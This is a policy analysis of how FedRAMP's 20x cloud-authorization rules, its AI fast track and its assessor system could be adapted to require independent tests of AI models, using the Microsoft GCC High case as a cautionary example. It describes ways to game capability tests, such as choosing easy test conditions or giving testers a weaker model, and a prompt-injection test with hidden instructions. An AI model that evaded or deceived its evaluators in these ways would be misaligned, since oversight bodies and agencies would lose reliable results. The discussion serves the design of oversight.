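A proper comparison would count serious incidents per service per year under Rev5 and 20x, adjusting for the size and kind of service. Providers of both types must report incidents, so FedRAMP should have the raw data. It would have to interpret them with care, because a provider that checks its systems every three days may find and report intrusions that one that checks less often misses. FedRAMP also has limited time to make the comparison, since it plans to retire Rev5.

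### The Consolidated Rules and their timetable

FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, released on June 24, turned 20x from a pilot into a regular path. They also carried much of the new evidence over to Rev5, whose providers must replace their system security plans with a Security Decision Record. The main dates below come from FedRAMP and, for 2028, from the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026).

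| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | Most of the new rules begin to bind applicants for 20x certification |
| August 3, 2026 | 20x applications open for Class A |
| August 31, 2026 | 20x applications open for Classes B and C |
| December 7, 2026 | Rules on detecting and fixing vulnerabilities bind all providers, with a grace period to March 7, 2027 |
| January 1, 2027 | The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for everyone, subject to grace periods |
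| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not comply lose their certification |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications end |

20x still has a very short track record outside its pilots. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C on November 2, 2026. Twelve days earlier, it had started marking pilot certifications in the Marketplace so that agencies could tell them from full ones.

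Class D, the highest class, has no regular 20x path yet. FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on October 15, 2026, less than eight months before it stops taking new Rev5 applications. If that pilot runs late, new services that need Class D could be unable to apply through either path for a while. This would affect AI companies that want agencies to use their models on the agencies' most sensitive unclassified data.

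Unlike the other classes, Class A lets a provider enter with a recent SOC 2 Type II report plus evidence on the seven basic indicators, so FedRAMP relies heavily on an examination that another party designed and carried out. Although Phase 1 participants had shown no interest in reusing such audits, the option matters for model testing because it gives FedRAMP a working example of accepting an outside body's report in place of its own assessor's work.

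### An indicator for model tests

The 46 indicators leave out what a model can do, so a requirement for model tests would need a new one. Whether FedRAMP has the legal power to add it is a separate matter. In the style of the existing list, it might read:

> **Testing Model Capabilities.** An independent body persistently tests each AI model in the cloud service offering for dangerous capabilities, and the provider reviews the results before agencies can use the model.

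It looks at home among the others, and the trouble starts when the chat company tries to fill in its Security Decision Record.

The company would first have to name its measures. According to Crowell & Moring, providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods under the Consolidated Rules. This works for a firewall because different ways of checking whether a forbidden address is reachable should give the same answer. Capability test scores, however, depend on how the test is run. The company could choose DualChem's chemistry questions or an easier set, allow the model one attempt or fifty, and leave the product's filters on or turn them off. Each choice can be defended and each changes the score, so a provider that wants a low score has many ways to get one without lying.

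FedRAMP could close this gap by naming the tests and their conditions in the indicator itself. It would then have to update the list as models outgrew each test, and it would again be prescribing methods, which 20x was supposed to end.

The independent body would also need access to the model with the safeguards off, perhaps before release. FedRAMP assessors already read providers' code, but the chat company may not be able to grant this kind of access. If the company rents its model from another firm, it has neither the weights nor a version without filters, and the firm that has both might not be the applicant. Assessors are also mostly security specialists, who may not know whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is correct.

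The company would then have to report its result, but FedRAMP designed the original indicators to be true or false, and DualChem produces a percentage. No agreed score separates an acceptable model from a dangerous one. The right threshold might also depend on the product, since a model with strong chemistry skills and good filters could pose less risk than a mediocre one without filters. FedRAMP's own experience would be little help in setting a threshold. Even in Phase 2, which covered ordinary security, assessors complained that they did not know how deep or broad their testing had to be.

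FedRAMP's standard for good evidence creates a smaller difficulty. Its January 2026 proposal, which covered Rev5 but described 20x as built on the same principle, favored "deterministic telemetry", or factual, reproducible data taken directly from a system. Generative AI outputs did not qualify. A multiple-choice test scored by a script might meet this standard if the tester ran the questions enough times to get a stable average. A test in which one model grades another's essays on synthesis routes probably would not, and many of the more realistic tests need some grading of that sort.

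Finally, the rules allow a provider with no measures for an indicator to explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers. This flexibility is sensible for most indicators, since a service without a physical office, for example, needs no policy for one. But a vendor could also respond to the model-test indicator by explaining why its model had not been tested. FedRAMP might reject that explanation, but whether the indicator worked as a testing requirement would depend on the reviewer.

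### The case for repeated checks

Supporters of using 20x for AI can fairly answer much of this by arguing that the old method would suit models even worse. An annual report on GPT-5.5, written when OpenAI opened its federal service in April 2026, would have described a superseded model by July, with nine months left before the next report. Whatever its faults, a system built around frequent checks is at least designed for a product that will change.

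One FedRAMP indicator already requires providers to automate the testing of changes throughout deployment. A provider could add model tests to this process, so that each new version had to answer a fixed set of questions before it went live. The provider and agency could then see a sudden jump in the results. They could also catch changes made without a new model, such as rewritten instructions for the assistant or a loosened filter. Daily results suit this well, because a rate that drifts from 2 percent to 9 percent is informative even without an agreed limit. FedRAMP's Phase 2 recap similarly noted that trends in security data over time gave users more confidence in a provider.

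The argument is strongest for tests of a model's tendencies. Suppose the chat company hid instructions in a hundred sample claims every three days and counted how often the assistant obeyed them. The test would be inexpensive to run, needs the filters on, and concerns the leakage of federal data, which FedRAMP already covers. But the company would be running its own test and could tune the assistant to pass it, so the assessor would need to bring fresh samples each year. Assessors already do something similar when they try to get past a firewall.

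The case for testing every three days is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. The same weights will score about the same each time, so repeating the tests adds almost nothing until the model changes. The Hugging Face break-in also began with a test of this kind, so requiring every AI vendor to run such tests twice a week would create the hazard the tests are meant to measure.

A narrower indicator would keep the outside test and automate only the part that suits automation:

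> **Matching Tested Models.** Each AI model available to agencies matches a version on which an independent body has reported capability results.

The indicator would be true if the running model is the version that was tested. A provider that holds the weights could check this every day by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the running model with the one in the tester's report, much as FedRAMP already expects for other software under its integrity indicator. The tester would examine each version once, on behalf of every cloud that sells it, and FedRAMP would accept the report as it accepts a SOC 2 report at Class A. The indicator would be false for a new model until somebody had tested it. One weakness is that a company that rents its model would have to rely on the host's word about the version, though the host could be asked to publish the fingerprint.

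The narrower version still sets no pass mark, so a model with alarming scores would satisfy the indicator as well as a harmless one. An agency would know that somebody had tested the model, and it could read the results. Every vendor's release schedule would also depend on how fast the testers worked.

FedRAMP would also have to decide when to introduce a model-test indicator. The program has promised that its rules will stay stable through the end of 2028, according to MeriTalk (2026), yet FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* describes a rulebook that takes in new threats and technologies every year. So far the indicators themselves have barely changed. In October 2026 FedRAMP added eight NIST controls to the five already associated with the network indicator, without changing the indicator's wording. It could not add model testing that way, because no existing indicator covers the subject.

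## The fast track for AI services and the conditions attached to it

FedRAMP could seek model tests without writing a new indicator by offering faster review to vendors that agree to them. It already makes similar bargains. Since August 2025, it has given certain AI chat services priority, placing them near the front of its review queue without relaxing the security requirements.

The fast track goes back to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required a framework for prioritizing emerging technologies, starting with generative AI. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft dated January 26, proposed giving priority to up to three services each in chat, coding tools and image generators. FedRAMP expected the review itself to take as long as for any similar service.

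The draft also contained something close to a model test. A provider would have had to choose a public benchmark and report its own result, showing that its model scored in the top quarter of the benchmark's leaderboard. The options for chat services included MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across many subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The requirement was meant to confirm that a service was a capable chat or coding tool, unlike a test of dangerous capabilities, where a high score is a warning.

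FedRAMP dropped the idea before the framework took effect. It received more than 200 comments, and the final version of June 2024 asked only for a public link to a model card, a developer's description of a model's features, intended uses and limits. FedRAMP said AI was changing too fast to keep a list of benchmarks relevant, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools*. It would use the cards only to check that a service was the kind of AI its vendor claimed.

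That explanation is a strong argument against having FedRAMP itself choose the tests and passing scores. It is a weaker argument against requiring that a body such as CAISI has tested the model, because CAISI would then have to keep the tests current. According to its changelog, FedRAMP removed the framework from its website on January 28, 2025, after President Trump rescinded Biden's order.

### The 2025 criteria

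The current fast track took six days to set up. According to GSA, the CIO Council, a group of agency chief information officers that OMB chairs, wrote to the FedRAMP Board on August 12, 2025, to request urgent priority for "conversational AI engines" that federal workers would use routinely. The Board recommended the change in an electronic vote, and the criteria in FedRAMP (2025) took effect on August 18. The changelog lists no draft for public comment. GSA admitted that the effort would delay some of FedRAMP's other projects.

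A service must meet all five criteria.

| Criterion | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Single sign-on, automatic account management, role-based access and real-time analytics | Product features, most of which also help security |
| Guaranteed separation and protection of customer data | Security |
| Demand from at least five large agencies, or a specific recommendation from the CIO Council | Demand |
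| Availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule | Purchasing |
| Ability to meet the requirements for 20x within two months of acceptance | Security and readiness |

Single sign-on lets staff use their agency login, and automatic account management removes a person's access when they leave. Both features overlap with what an assessor checks. Real-time analytics are mostly a convenience for managers who want to track use of the tool.

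The data criterion comes closest to regulating the model itself. If a vendor trains a model on an agency's data, nothing the model learned may leave the agency's environment without permission. The vendor has to control where the trained model goes but does not have to find out what it can do.

The demand requirement is much stricter than it was in 2024, when a service needed three points. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) gave one point for a current agency customer, half a point for a certified cloud service that used the product, and a quarter for a potential customer. A small company with one agency customer, two such cloud services and four prospects could qualify. Under the 2025 criteria, it would need demand from five of the two dozen largest agencies, those covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or the backing of the CIO Council.

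**Purchasing.** The Multiple Award Schedule is GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. A listing there has no bearing on whether a service protects data, yet GSA requires one for a place in the security queue. Of the five conditions, this is the most useful precedent for anyone proposing a model-test condition.

**Readiness.** The two-month limit is a forecast that the vendor makes when it enters the fast track. None of the services whose dates are public met it, and FedRAMP certified them anyway.

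None of the criteria requires a model test, and FedRAMP no longer asks for a model card. It asked AI vendors for less information about their models in 2025 than in 2024.

### What priority was worth

In 2025, priority gave services access to FedRAMP's 20x pilots as well as an earlier place in the queue. FedRAMP closed the first pilot to general submissions on August 18, the day the criteria took effect, but prioritized services could still apply. They could also enter the second pilot without having passed the first. Because 20x requires no agency sponsor, priority was nearly the only way in for a newcomer without one. It also made agency help with the process unnecessary. OpenAI had at one point sought such help from the US Agency for International Development, its first enterprise customer, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

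FedRAMP also advised prioritized vendors before they applied and helped them win over agencies afterward. FedRAMP (2025) announced in December that it would, for the first time, do the assessor's work itself for these services. The security requirements did not change, but the same office examined the evidence and granted the certification.

| Service | Priority | Planned date for Low | First certification | Later progress under 20x |
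|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | September 2, 2025 | Early November 2025, later January 2026 | January 9, 2026 | Moderate (Class C), announced April 27, 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Probably by December 2025 | January 2026 | January 21, 2026, at Low | None so far |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Announced November 19, 2025 | January 2026 | February 1, 2026, at Low | Full Class C, announced November 2, 2026 |

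The process took a little over four months for **ChatGPT**. The government shutdown accounts for six weeks of that, which leaves nearly three months of working time, when the limit was two months. The date in the table comes from FedRAMP's Marketplace listing, which now describes a Class C service. OpenAI had probably reached only Low by that date, because FedRAMP had planned Low for January and OpenAI did not announce Moderate until April.

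**Gemini** was almost certainly the third of the three services that FedRAMP said in December 2025 had met the criteria. FedRAMP did not name the three, and its published list of prioritized services names only ChatGPT, but Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists FedRAMP as the assessor. According to Google Cloud, the certification covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, so the benefits office in the earlier example could not rely on it for medical claims. But Google already sold the same product to agencies at the High level, as part of its main cloud.

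**Perplexity** is a search company whose product draws on its own model, Sonar, and on other companies' models, including Claude and ChatGPT. It signed a contract on GSA's schedule at 25 cents per agency for 18 months, and GSA (2025) announced the company's priority at the same time. Perplexity reached Low about ten weeks later. In November 2026 it became the first company to earn a Class C certification that fully complies with the Consolidated Rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). The certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use the product. FedRAMP had opened Class C applications to everyone on August 31, so the decision took nine weeks at most. Perplexity had already gone through the pilot, so a newcomer might take longer.

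Anthropic has no certification of its own under 20x yet. GSA added the company to its schedule in August 2025, along with OpenAI and Google, according to FedScoop. It therefore met the purchasing criterion from the start, but neither FedRAMP's list nor GSA's announcements name it as a prioritized service. Will reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was among the developers of nearly 100 products that had begun the 20x process. By then it was offering a recent model, Fable 5.1, on its government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

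### Speed in exchange for model tests

The fast track shows that FedRAMP can make quicker treatment depend on conditions its security requirements do not cover, and that major vendors will accept those conditions. A sixth criterion could require that an independent body has reported capability results for every model the service offers.

The vendors gave up little to get on the fast track, however. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all wanted to be on GSA's schedule, where they could sell to every agency at once, and large customers expect features such as single sign-on anyway. Capability tests are a greater burden because the developer has to give outsiders access to a model with its safeguards off, and perhaps wait for the results.

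The sixth criterion would add almost no cost for OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers that already have agreements with CAISI, and would mostly reward them for what they do now. It could still be useful if it required them to show agencies the test results. Perplexity could point to tests of Claude and ChatGPT but would need to have Sonar tested or leave it out of the federal product. The condition would put the most pressure on developers without an agreement, who would also have to negotiate access before they could start.

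Whether they would bother depends on how much time priority still saves. In 2025, a vendor without priority could spend months looking for a sponsor before its review began. Any provider can now apply under 20x without a sponsor, and reviews are faster. By December 2025 FedRAMP was processing Rev5 packages faster than its 30-day target. GSA reported that the average authorization time had dropped to about five weeks, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). If priority cuts a five-week review to two weeks, a vendor saves three weeks, so a model test that takes a month would leave it worse off than an ordinary review.

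Adding a testing condition to the fast track would have worked better a year earlier. FedRAMP planned to open 20x Low and Moderate to everyone by January 2026 (FedRAMP, 2025) but did not do so until the end of August. During the delay, a newcomer would have found it hard to refuse a sixth criterion. A testing condition works best when ordinary reviews are slow, and FedRAMP has since sped them up, removing most of the fast track's advantage.

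Access to Class D, the level for the most sensitive unclassified data, is probably the most valuable of the things that remain scarce. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot it under 20x in late 2026 and to make it a regular option in early 2027. The pilot will be similar to earlier ones, in which FedRAMP worked closely with a few early adopters. An AI company that wants to handle tax or law enforcement files might well accept a model test to get a place in the pilot. The condition would also be easier to defend, because the case for testing models is stronger when they are used in such work.

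FedRAMP's help with agencies is also limited. In May 2026 most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package, and many did not know what to do with one, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). FedRAMP had promised to meet with officials and explain the packages of prioritized services. It had 28 staff in September 2025, down from 80, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), so it could hardly do that for 100 products. A long queue may also return as more products arrive, which would make priority more valuable again.

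The condition could also be useful as a signal. Greg Barbaccia, the Federal Chief Information Officer, described the priority list in September 2025 as "our way of telling you exactly what the government wants", and said that companies do too much guessing in the early stages of research and development. If model tests were on that list, a developer might arrange them early, even if it never applied for priority. Such a signal takes little effort to send, but it only works if vendors believe that agencies will buy accordingly. So far the Marketplace lists one agency authorization for ChatGPT and two for Gemini. FedRAMP says that agencies use the pilot products widely but admits that it lacks the data to show it.

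### Vendors already certified

A condition on priority applies when a vendor is seeking FedRAMP certification. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity are already certified, so a sixth criterion added now would not affect them unless their vendors sought something more from FedRAMP. The larger cloud providers never needed the fast track. Google's High certification dates from December 2019, before Gemini existed, and agencies can now use Gemini under it.

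The 2024 framework already had this gap. FedRAMP reserved priority for new entrants and told certified providers to add generative AI through its process for significant changes, which now requires only a notice in most cases. A condition on priority would therefore have covered the models ChatGPT offered in September 2025 but not their successors.

Claude would also have avoided the testing condition, though for a different reason. Even if FedRAMP had required model tests for priority from the beginning, Anthropic could have reached federal users without priority, through other companies' clouds. The condition would have affected Claude only indirectly, through Perplexity, which would have needed test results for a model it does not own.

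FedRAMP would get further chances to ask for model testing when vendors move up a class, because each move requires a new assessment. OpenAI went from Low to Moderate within four months and Perplexity within nine. FedRAMP could offer priority on each upgrade in return for tests of the models then in use and a promise to have later models tested. It would have trouble enforcing the promise, since a vendor that has received its quick review has nothing more to gain from the deal. To enforce it, FedRAMP would have to make testing a condition of keeping the certification, which is a much bigger step than reviewing some vendors sooner.

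The fast track also selects services by how many federal workers would use them, which is a poor guide to which models most need testing. According to OpenAI, the federal version of ChatGPT supports only its ordinary chat mode. A company selling an autonomous hacking agent to a few security specialists would probably not qualify for priority and so would not face the condition.

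## Who tests, who pays and who can refuse

FedRAMP already recognizes private firms that examine cloud services, and the simplest way to carry out a testing condition would be to have them examine models too. Whether that would work depends on the firms' competence to find problems, their independence to report them, and the authority of whoever receives the reports to act on them. A system can have one of these without the others. A skilled tester may soften a finding because the client pays the bill, and an honest one may send a damning report to an office that has no practical way to refuse the product.

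### The assessor's job

For most of the program's history, a firm that wanted to become a FedRAMP assessor has had to pass a review by A2LA, a nonprofit accreditation body. A2LA checks the firm against extra FedRAMP requirements and ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that do inspections, which covers impartiality as well as technical skill. FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize the firm and list it in the Marketplace. The FedRAMP Authorization Act also requires assessors to tell GSA every year about any foreign ownership or influence.

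Kratos, a defense contractor, is one of the oldest assessors. Its Marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Kratos*, shows that it has been recognized since August 27, 2012, and lists 50 assessments, up to Class D.

Assessors apply standards that others wrote, whether NIST's controls or FedRAMP's indicators. Under Rev5, the work may begin with a readiness review. In that review, the assessor Coalfire says it checks that the boundary shows every outside service, connection and data flow, and then writes up the service's strengths, weaknesses and overall maturity. For the full assessment, Coalfire first writes a plan of its methods and timetable. After the tests, the assessor reports how well the service meets the requirements and what risks remain.

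FedRAMP's staff then check the package for completeness, consistency, accuracy and clarity, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0003 Review Initiation Checks (RICs)*, a proposal for helping companies prepare. They do this mostly by reading. The director and each agency's authorizing official then decide separately.

FedRAMP can also discipline a firm that does poor work. Under the performance standards it used before the 2026 rules, it could start with a consultation, then mark the firm as "in remediation", and finally revoke its recognition. A2LA could separately withdraw the firm's accreditation. Revocation hurts the firm's clients, who have to find and pay a new assessor, so FedRAMP has a reason to revoke sparingly.

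### Payment by the company under examination

The cloud company chooses its assessor and pays the fee. This spares Congress from funding the examinations, puts the cost on the company that profits from the sale, and lets the supply of assessors grow with demand. But a strict assessor may lose the client to a more lenient one.

A ProPublica article about Microsoft's work for the Defense Department examined this relationship. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP accreditations compared Microsoft's role to "leading the witness". Kratos told ProPublica that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately", but it did not say whether Microsoft had documented its controls accurately in the security plan it gave the department. One former employee's remark is weak evidence about the whole industry, though the incentive is clear without it.

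Some assessors also sell advice on how to pass. Kratos' undated leaflet *FedRAMP* advertises teams trained for both advisory and assessment projects. The accreditation rules have long barred a firm from assessing a service that it helped to prepare, but firms still want to stay on good terms with companies that might buy either kind of work.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise the same objection to proposals for an industry-funded AI evaluation body. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Tabassi is a former chief AI advisor at NIST. The three compare such a body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. In FedRAMP, government staff read the assessor's work before they certify a service, a safeguard that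 investors mostly lacked. Microsoft's GCC High is the best-documented case in which those staff had serious doubts.

### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a version of Office 365, Microsoft's email and office software, for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive government data. FedRAMP certified it in late 2024 at the High level, now Class D. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, described how the service obtained its certification.

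The Justice Department adopted a Microsoft cloud service in early 2020. Melinda Rogers, then the department's chief information officer, made the decision after outside reviews and an internal audit, according to Newsmax's *Biden Officials Tied to Microsoft Cloud Adoption Now at Firm* (2026), which summarizes ProPublica's reporting. That decision put the service on the FedRAMP Marketplace, where other agencies could see it. A dispute with FedRAMP's reviewers followed and lasted more than four years.

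The reviewers wanted to know how Microsoft protected sensitive information as it moved between servers. The question is basic because an intruder inside a network may be able to read unprotected data crossing it. The reviewers said Microsoft tried for years to explain its protections fully and failed. Some also worried that the firms that had originally cleared the service had a conflict of interest, because Microsoft had paid them.

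In 2023 the White House told the reviewers that Chinese state hackers had read the emails of the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other officials. Newsmax reports that the hackers got into "GCC". Microsoft also uses that name for a separate government service with fewer restrictions, so it is unclear from the report whether GCC High itself was breached. After the intrusion, the reviewers told Microsoft it would have to restart the process to get full approval.

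Microsoft and the Justice Department pushed back. At a December meeting, John Bergin, who handled Microsoft's government cloud, argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the security claims because the department had already accepted them. Rogers urged the reviewers to "get this thing over the line". Eric Mill, a former GSA cloud strategy official, said that FedRAMP's staff and contractors thought Rogers was unwilling to put pressure on Microsoft.

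By late 2024 the reviewers still did not have their answers. An internal report that Dudley and Burke obtained cited a "lack of proper detailed security documentation", which left a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". ProPublica took its headline from one reviewer's blunter verdict. FedRAMP approved the service anyway. Agencies had been free to deploy GCC High during the review, and it had spread through the government and the defense industry. According to ProPublica, the reviewers concluded that they had "little choice", largely because so much of Washington already used it.

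Microsoft replied on the day the investigation appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the company's vice president for Office 365, wrote that the reporting was flawed and that the service had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He described repeated exchanges with reviewers as normal for a large service, and noted that the approval came with a plan for fixing the remaining items and that agency officials make the final decision to accept risk. These points are compatible with ProPublica's account, but Lorimer did not address the internal report's statement about lack of confidence or the claim that FedRAMP approved the service because agencies already depended on it.

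GSA gave ProPublica only a general answer, saying that a matter goes to investigators if there is credible evidence that a provider made materially false representations. That policy covers false statements, but the reviewers had complained that they could not get enough information to judge.

According to Dudley and Burke, Justice Department officials learned in 2025 from an earlier ProPublica investigation that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to service its sensitive cloud systems, including GCC High. The department prohibits non-US citizens from assisting with IT maintenance. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

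Rogers and Lisa Monaco, who was deputy attorney general until January 2025, now work at Microsoft, as the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026) also reported. Microsoft says the hirings are unrelated to the approval.

### The limits of a single case

ProPublica investigated GCC High because it looked like a failure, so this one case among hundreds of certified services doesn't show how many others were approved with unanswered questions. Microsoft is also an extreme example, because few vendors have a product as large and complicated as Office 365, and fewer have the Justice Department's support. A payroll company that couldn't explain its data flows would probably have lost its sponsor well before four years had passed.

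The case also does not prove that GCC High was insecure, because the reviewers reported that they could not judge its security. A company can protect its data well even if its security is poorly documented, especially when the system has grown over many years.

But GCC High alone refutes the general claim that accredited assessors, independent government reviewers and a formal decision will together stop a product with serious open questions, because it went through all three. The government reviewers were competent enough to see what was missing, and Microsoft did not pay them, but they could not in practice refuse.

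Changing who paid the assessors would therefore not have solved the problem by itself, but it might have made the problem come up sooner. If an assessor with no financial stake in the outcome had refused to clear the service in 2020, the Justice Department would have had to decide what to do before the rest of the government was using it.

Assessors can also be deceived. According to Dudley and Burke, the Justice Department has indicted a former Accenture employee, accusing her of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from the company's assessors and telling others to conceal the "true state of the system" in demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. An AI developer could deceive testers by giving them a weaker model than the one it sells, which is one reason to compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of the running model.

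### Refusing a product that agencies already use

FedRAMP's director had the formal authority to reject GCC High, but the agencies using it would then have had to move their staff's email and files to another system or ignore OMB's policy. The disruption would have been immediate, while the benefit, a lower chance of some unknown failure, would have been hard to demonstrate. Each agency that joined during the review made rejection more disruptive. It also gave Microsoft less reason to answer the reviewers' questions, because the company was already making the sales that were supposed to depend on approval.

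FedRAMP had some power over Microsoft. It withheld its approval for years and at one point told the company to start over. It could perhaps have used measures short of refusal, such as restricting the kinds of data that agencies put in the service or barring new agencies from adopting it until Microsoft answered. Barring new agencies would have been the most useful measure, because a reviewer's formal power to refuse a product weakens as more agencies adopt it before the review is finished.

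Agencies are already using AI services before they are certified, as several did with xAI's Grok. New models make the problem worse, because staff might use one for weeks before an outside tester reports on it.

A model is easier to replace than an email system. An agency can switch a chat assistant to another model without moving years of stored messages, and several companies sell similar products. If a new model failed its tests, the agency could return to the previous one the same day, but only if the vendor still offered it. OpenAI does not keep previous models available on its federal API. A testing condition would be much easier to enforce if it required vendors to keep the last tested version running until the new one passed, because refusing the new model would then delay an upgrade by a few months without interrupting service.

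### Whether existing assessors could test models

Assessors' existing skills are best suited to cyber tests. They already employ people who try to break into systems and could tell whether an attack written by a model worked. Running the test takes different skills, because the tester has to give the model suitable tools, allow it enough attempts, and work out whether a failure reflects the model's limits or a badly designed task. Most assessors would have no relevant expertise for chemistry and biology tests.

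Accreditation to inspect cloud services doesn't demonstrate any of this, so FedRAMP or A2LA would need to create a new accreditation for each subject. It is also unclear what the examiners would ask. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no settled science of testing frontier models: the best models outgrow the benchmarks, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. They add that no institution, public or private, has yet done such evaluations at scale. The shortage of competence therefore extends well beyond FedRAMP's assessors, though other organizations are further along.

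An assessor can examine a cloud service because the provider that hired it owns the service and gives it access, but only a model's developer can give testers access to the model. Developers now decide for each release whether outsiders get access, and they require nondisclosure agreements. A developer would probably be more willing to give access to a firm it had hired than to a government team, so the arrangement with the best access might also be the least independent.

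A firm with access to several developers' unreleased models would also attract spies. Nguyen and colleagues expect any central testing body to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

Kratos claims in its leaflet that 70 percent of its team hold a clearance of Secret or higher. FedRAMP deals with unclassified data, so assessors do not need clearances for it, and other firms may have far fewer cleared staff. Many model tests also use unclassified questions, but testers would need clearances for classified ones, such as the cyber benchmarks that Executive Order 14409 calls for, and Secret might not be high enough. A firm running classified tests would also need approved rooms and computers powerful enough to run a frontier model in isolation.

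Existing assessors look better suited to the work around the tests than to the tests themselves. They could check that the test environment is secure, that the federal service uses the tested version of the model, and that the vendor gives agencies the results it promised. These checks involve examining systems and records, which the firms already do.

### Testing by CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has completed dozens of model evaluations, so it probably has more relevant experience than any FedRAMP assessor. Developers do not pay CAISI, so it does not depend on keeping them as clients.

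There are serious objections to having CAISI test the models. Its agreements are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to submit its model. Because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, an agency official might never see a finding that would affect a purchase. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization in Washington, doubts that CAISI has the money and staff to evaluate enough models within a 30-day window. FAS also thinks CAISI is the wrong place for classified testing because it is not a national security agency.

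Public funding does not guarantee independence either. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, and the government wants its agencies to adopt AI quickly. In the GCC High dispute, another part of the government put more persistent pressure on the reviewers than anyone except Microsoft.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government must do the testing at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. ARI would give the government's testers dedicated funding and special hiring powers, such as those of a national laboratory. It also proposes a permanent team to oversee each developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

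### Research centers on the FedRAMP pattern

FAS would give the job to federally funded research and development centers, which are research institutions, typically run by universities or nonprofits, that work mainly for a sponsoring agency. In a memo published with its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, FAS names four candidates: a MITRE center for national security engineering, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have done cyber and AI work for the government and already have secure facilities and cleared staff.

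The proposal concerns the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The NSA helps to set those benchmarks, and its director alone decides which models cross the threshold. FAS wants somebody else to do the testing in between and explicitly copies the arrangement from FedRAMP:

1. The national security agencies write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers its model, the Defense Department issues a task order to a center, and the developer gives the center access.
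3. The center runs the tests in an isolated environment and keeps the logs and code.
4. It reports to its sponsoring agency, for each standard, that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

Unlike under FedRAMP, developers would not pay the testers under the FAS proposal. Sponsors fund the centers, and the centers' agreements restrict outside work, so a developer could not reward a lenient center or drop a strict one. FAS estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterward.

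| Work | Staff-years |
|---|---|
| Running about 15 to 30 evaluations a year | 20 to 30 |
| Building secure facilities for the tests | 12 to 18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6 to 10 |
| Total | 38 to 58 |

If the low cost goes with the low number of evaluations and the high cost with the high number, each evaluation would cost about $1.5 million to run. That is modest for a company that trains frontier models, and the staff would take up less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centers. Six developers that each released a new model every quarter would need 24 evaluations a year, which is within the planned range. But the estimate covers only cyber tests, and adding biology or chemistry would raise it. FAS calls the staffing figure very general and hypothetical, and it leaves a firm cost estimate to the Defense Department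 and the centers.

The weakest part of the proposal is the centers' independence from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would sponsor the centers and receive their reports. FAS accepts that the arrangement reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. A center might hesitate to contradict its main source of income, and people have the same worry about Kratos and Microsoft.

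FAS also wants to reassure developers, who cannot see the benchmarks or check that the government applies them evenly. The research centers' reports would be classified too, so developers would have to trust a second institution without being able to check its work. Involving the centers might still help, because they would keep records that another cleared reviewer could examine later. Developers could still choose not to submit a model.

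FAS supports its plan with two precedents. The first is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a security program for defense contractors. The Software Engineering Institute helped the Defense Department design the program's standards and trained more than 160,000 contracting workers. This shows that a center can help build a testing program, but FAS is asking the centers to conduct the tests. The second precedent is FedRAMP, which FAS cites as proof that separating assessors from decision-makers works. The memo does not discuss GCC High, which is a counterexample. The separation gave the government a second opinion on Microsoft, but the decision-makers approved the product despite that opinion.

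### Private testers under government approval

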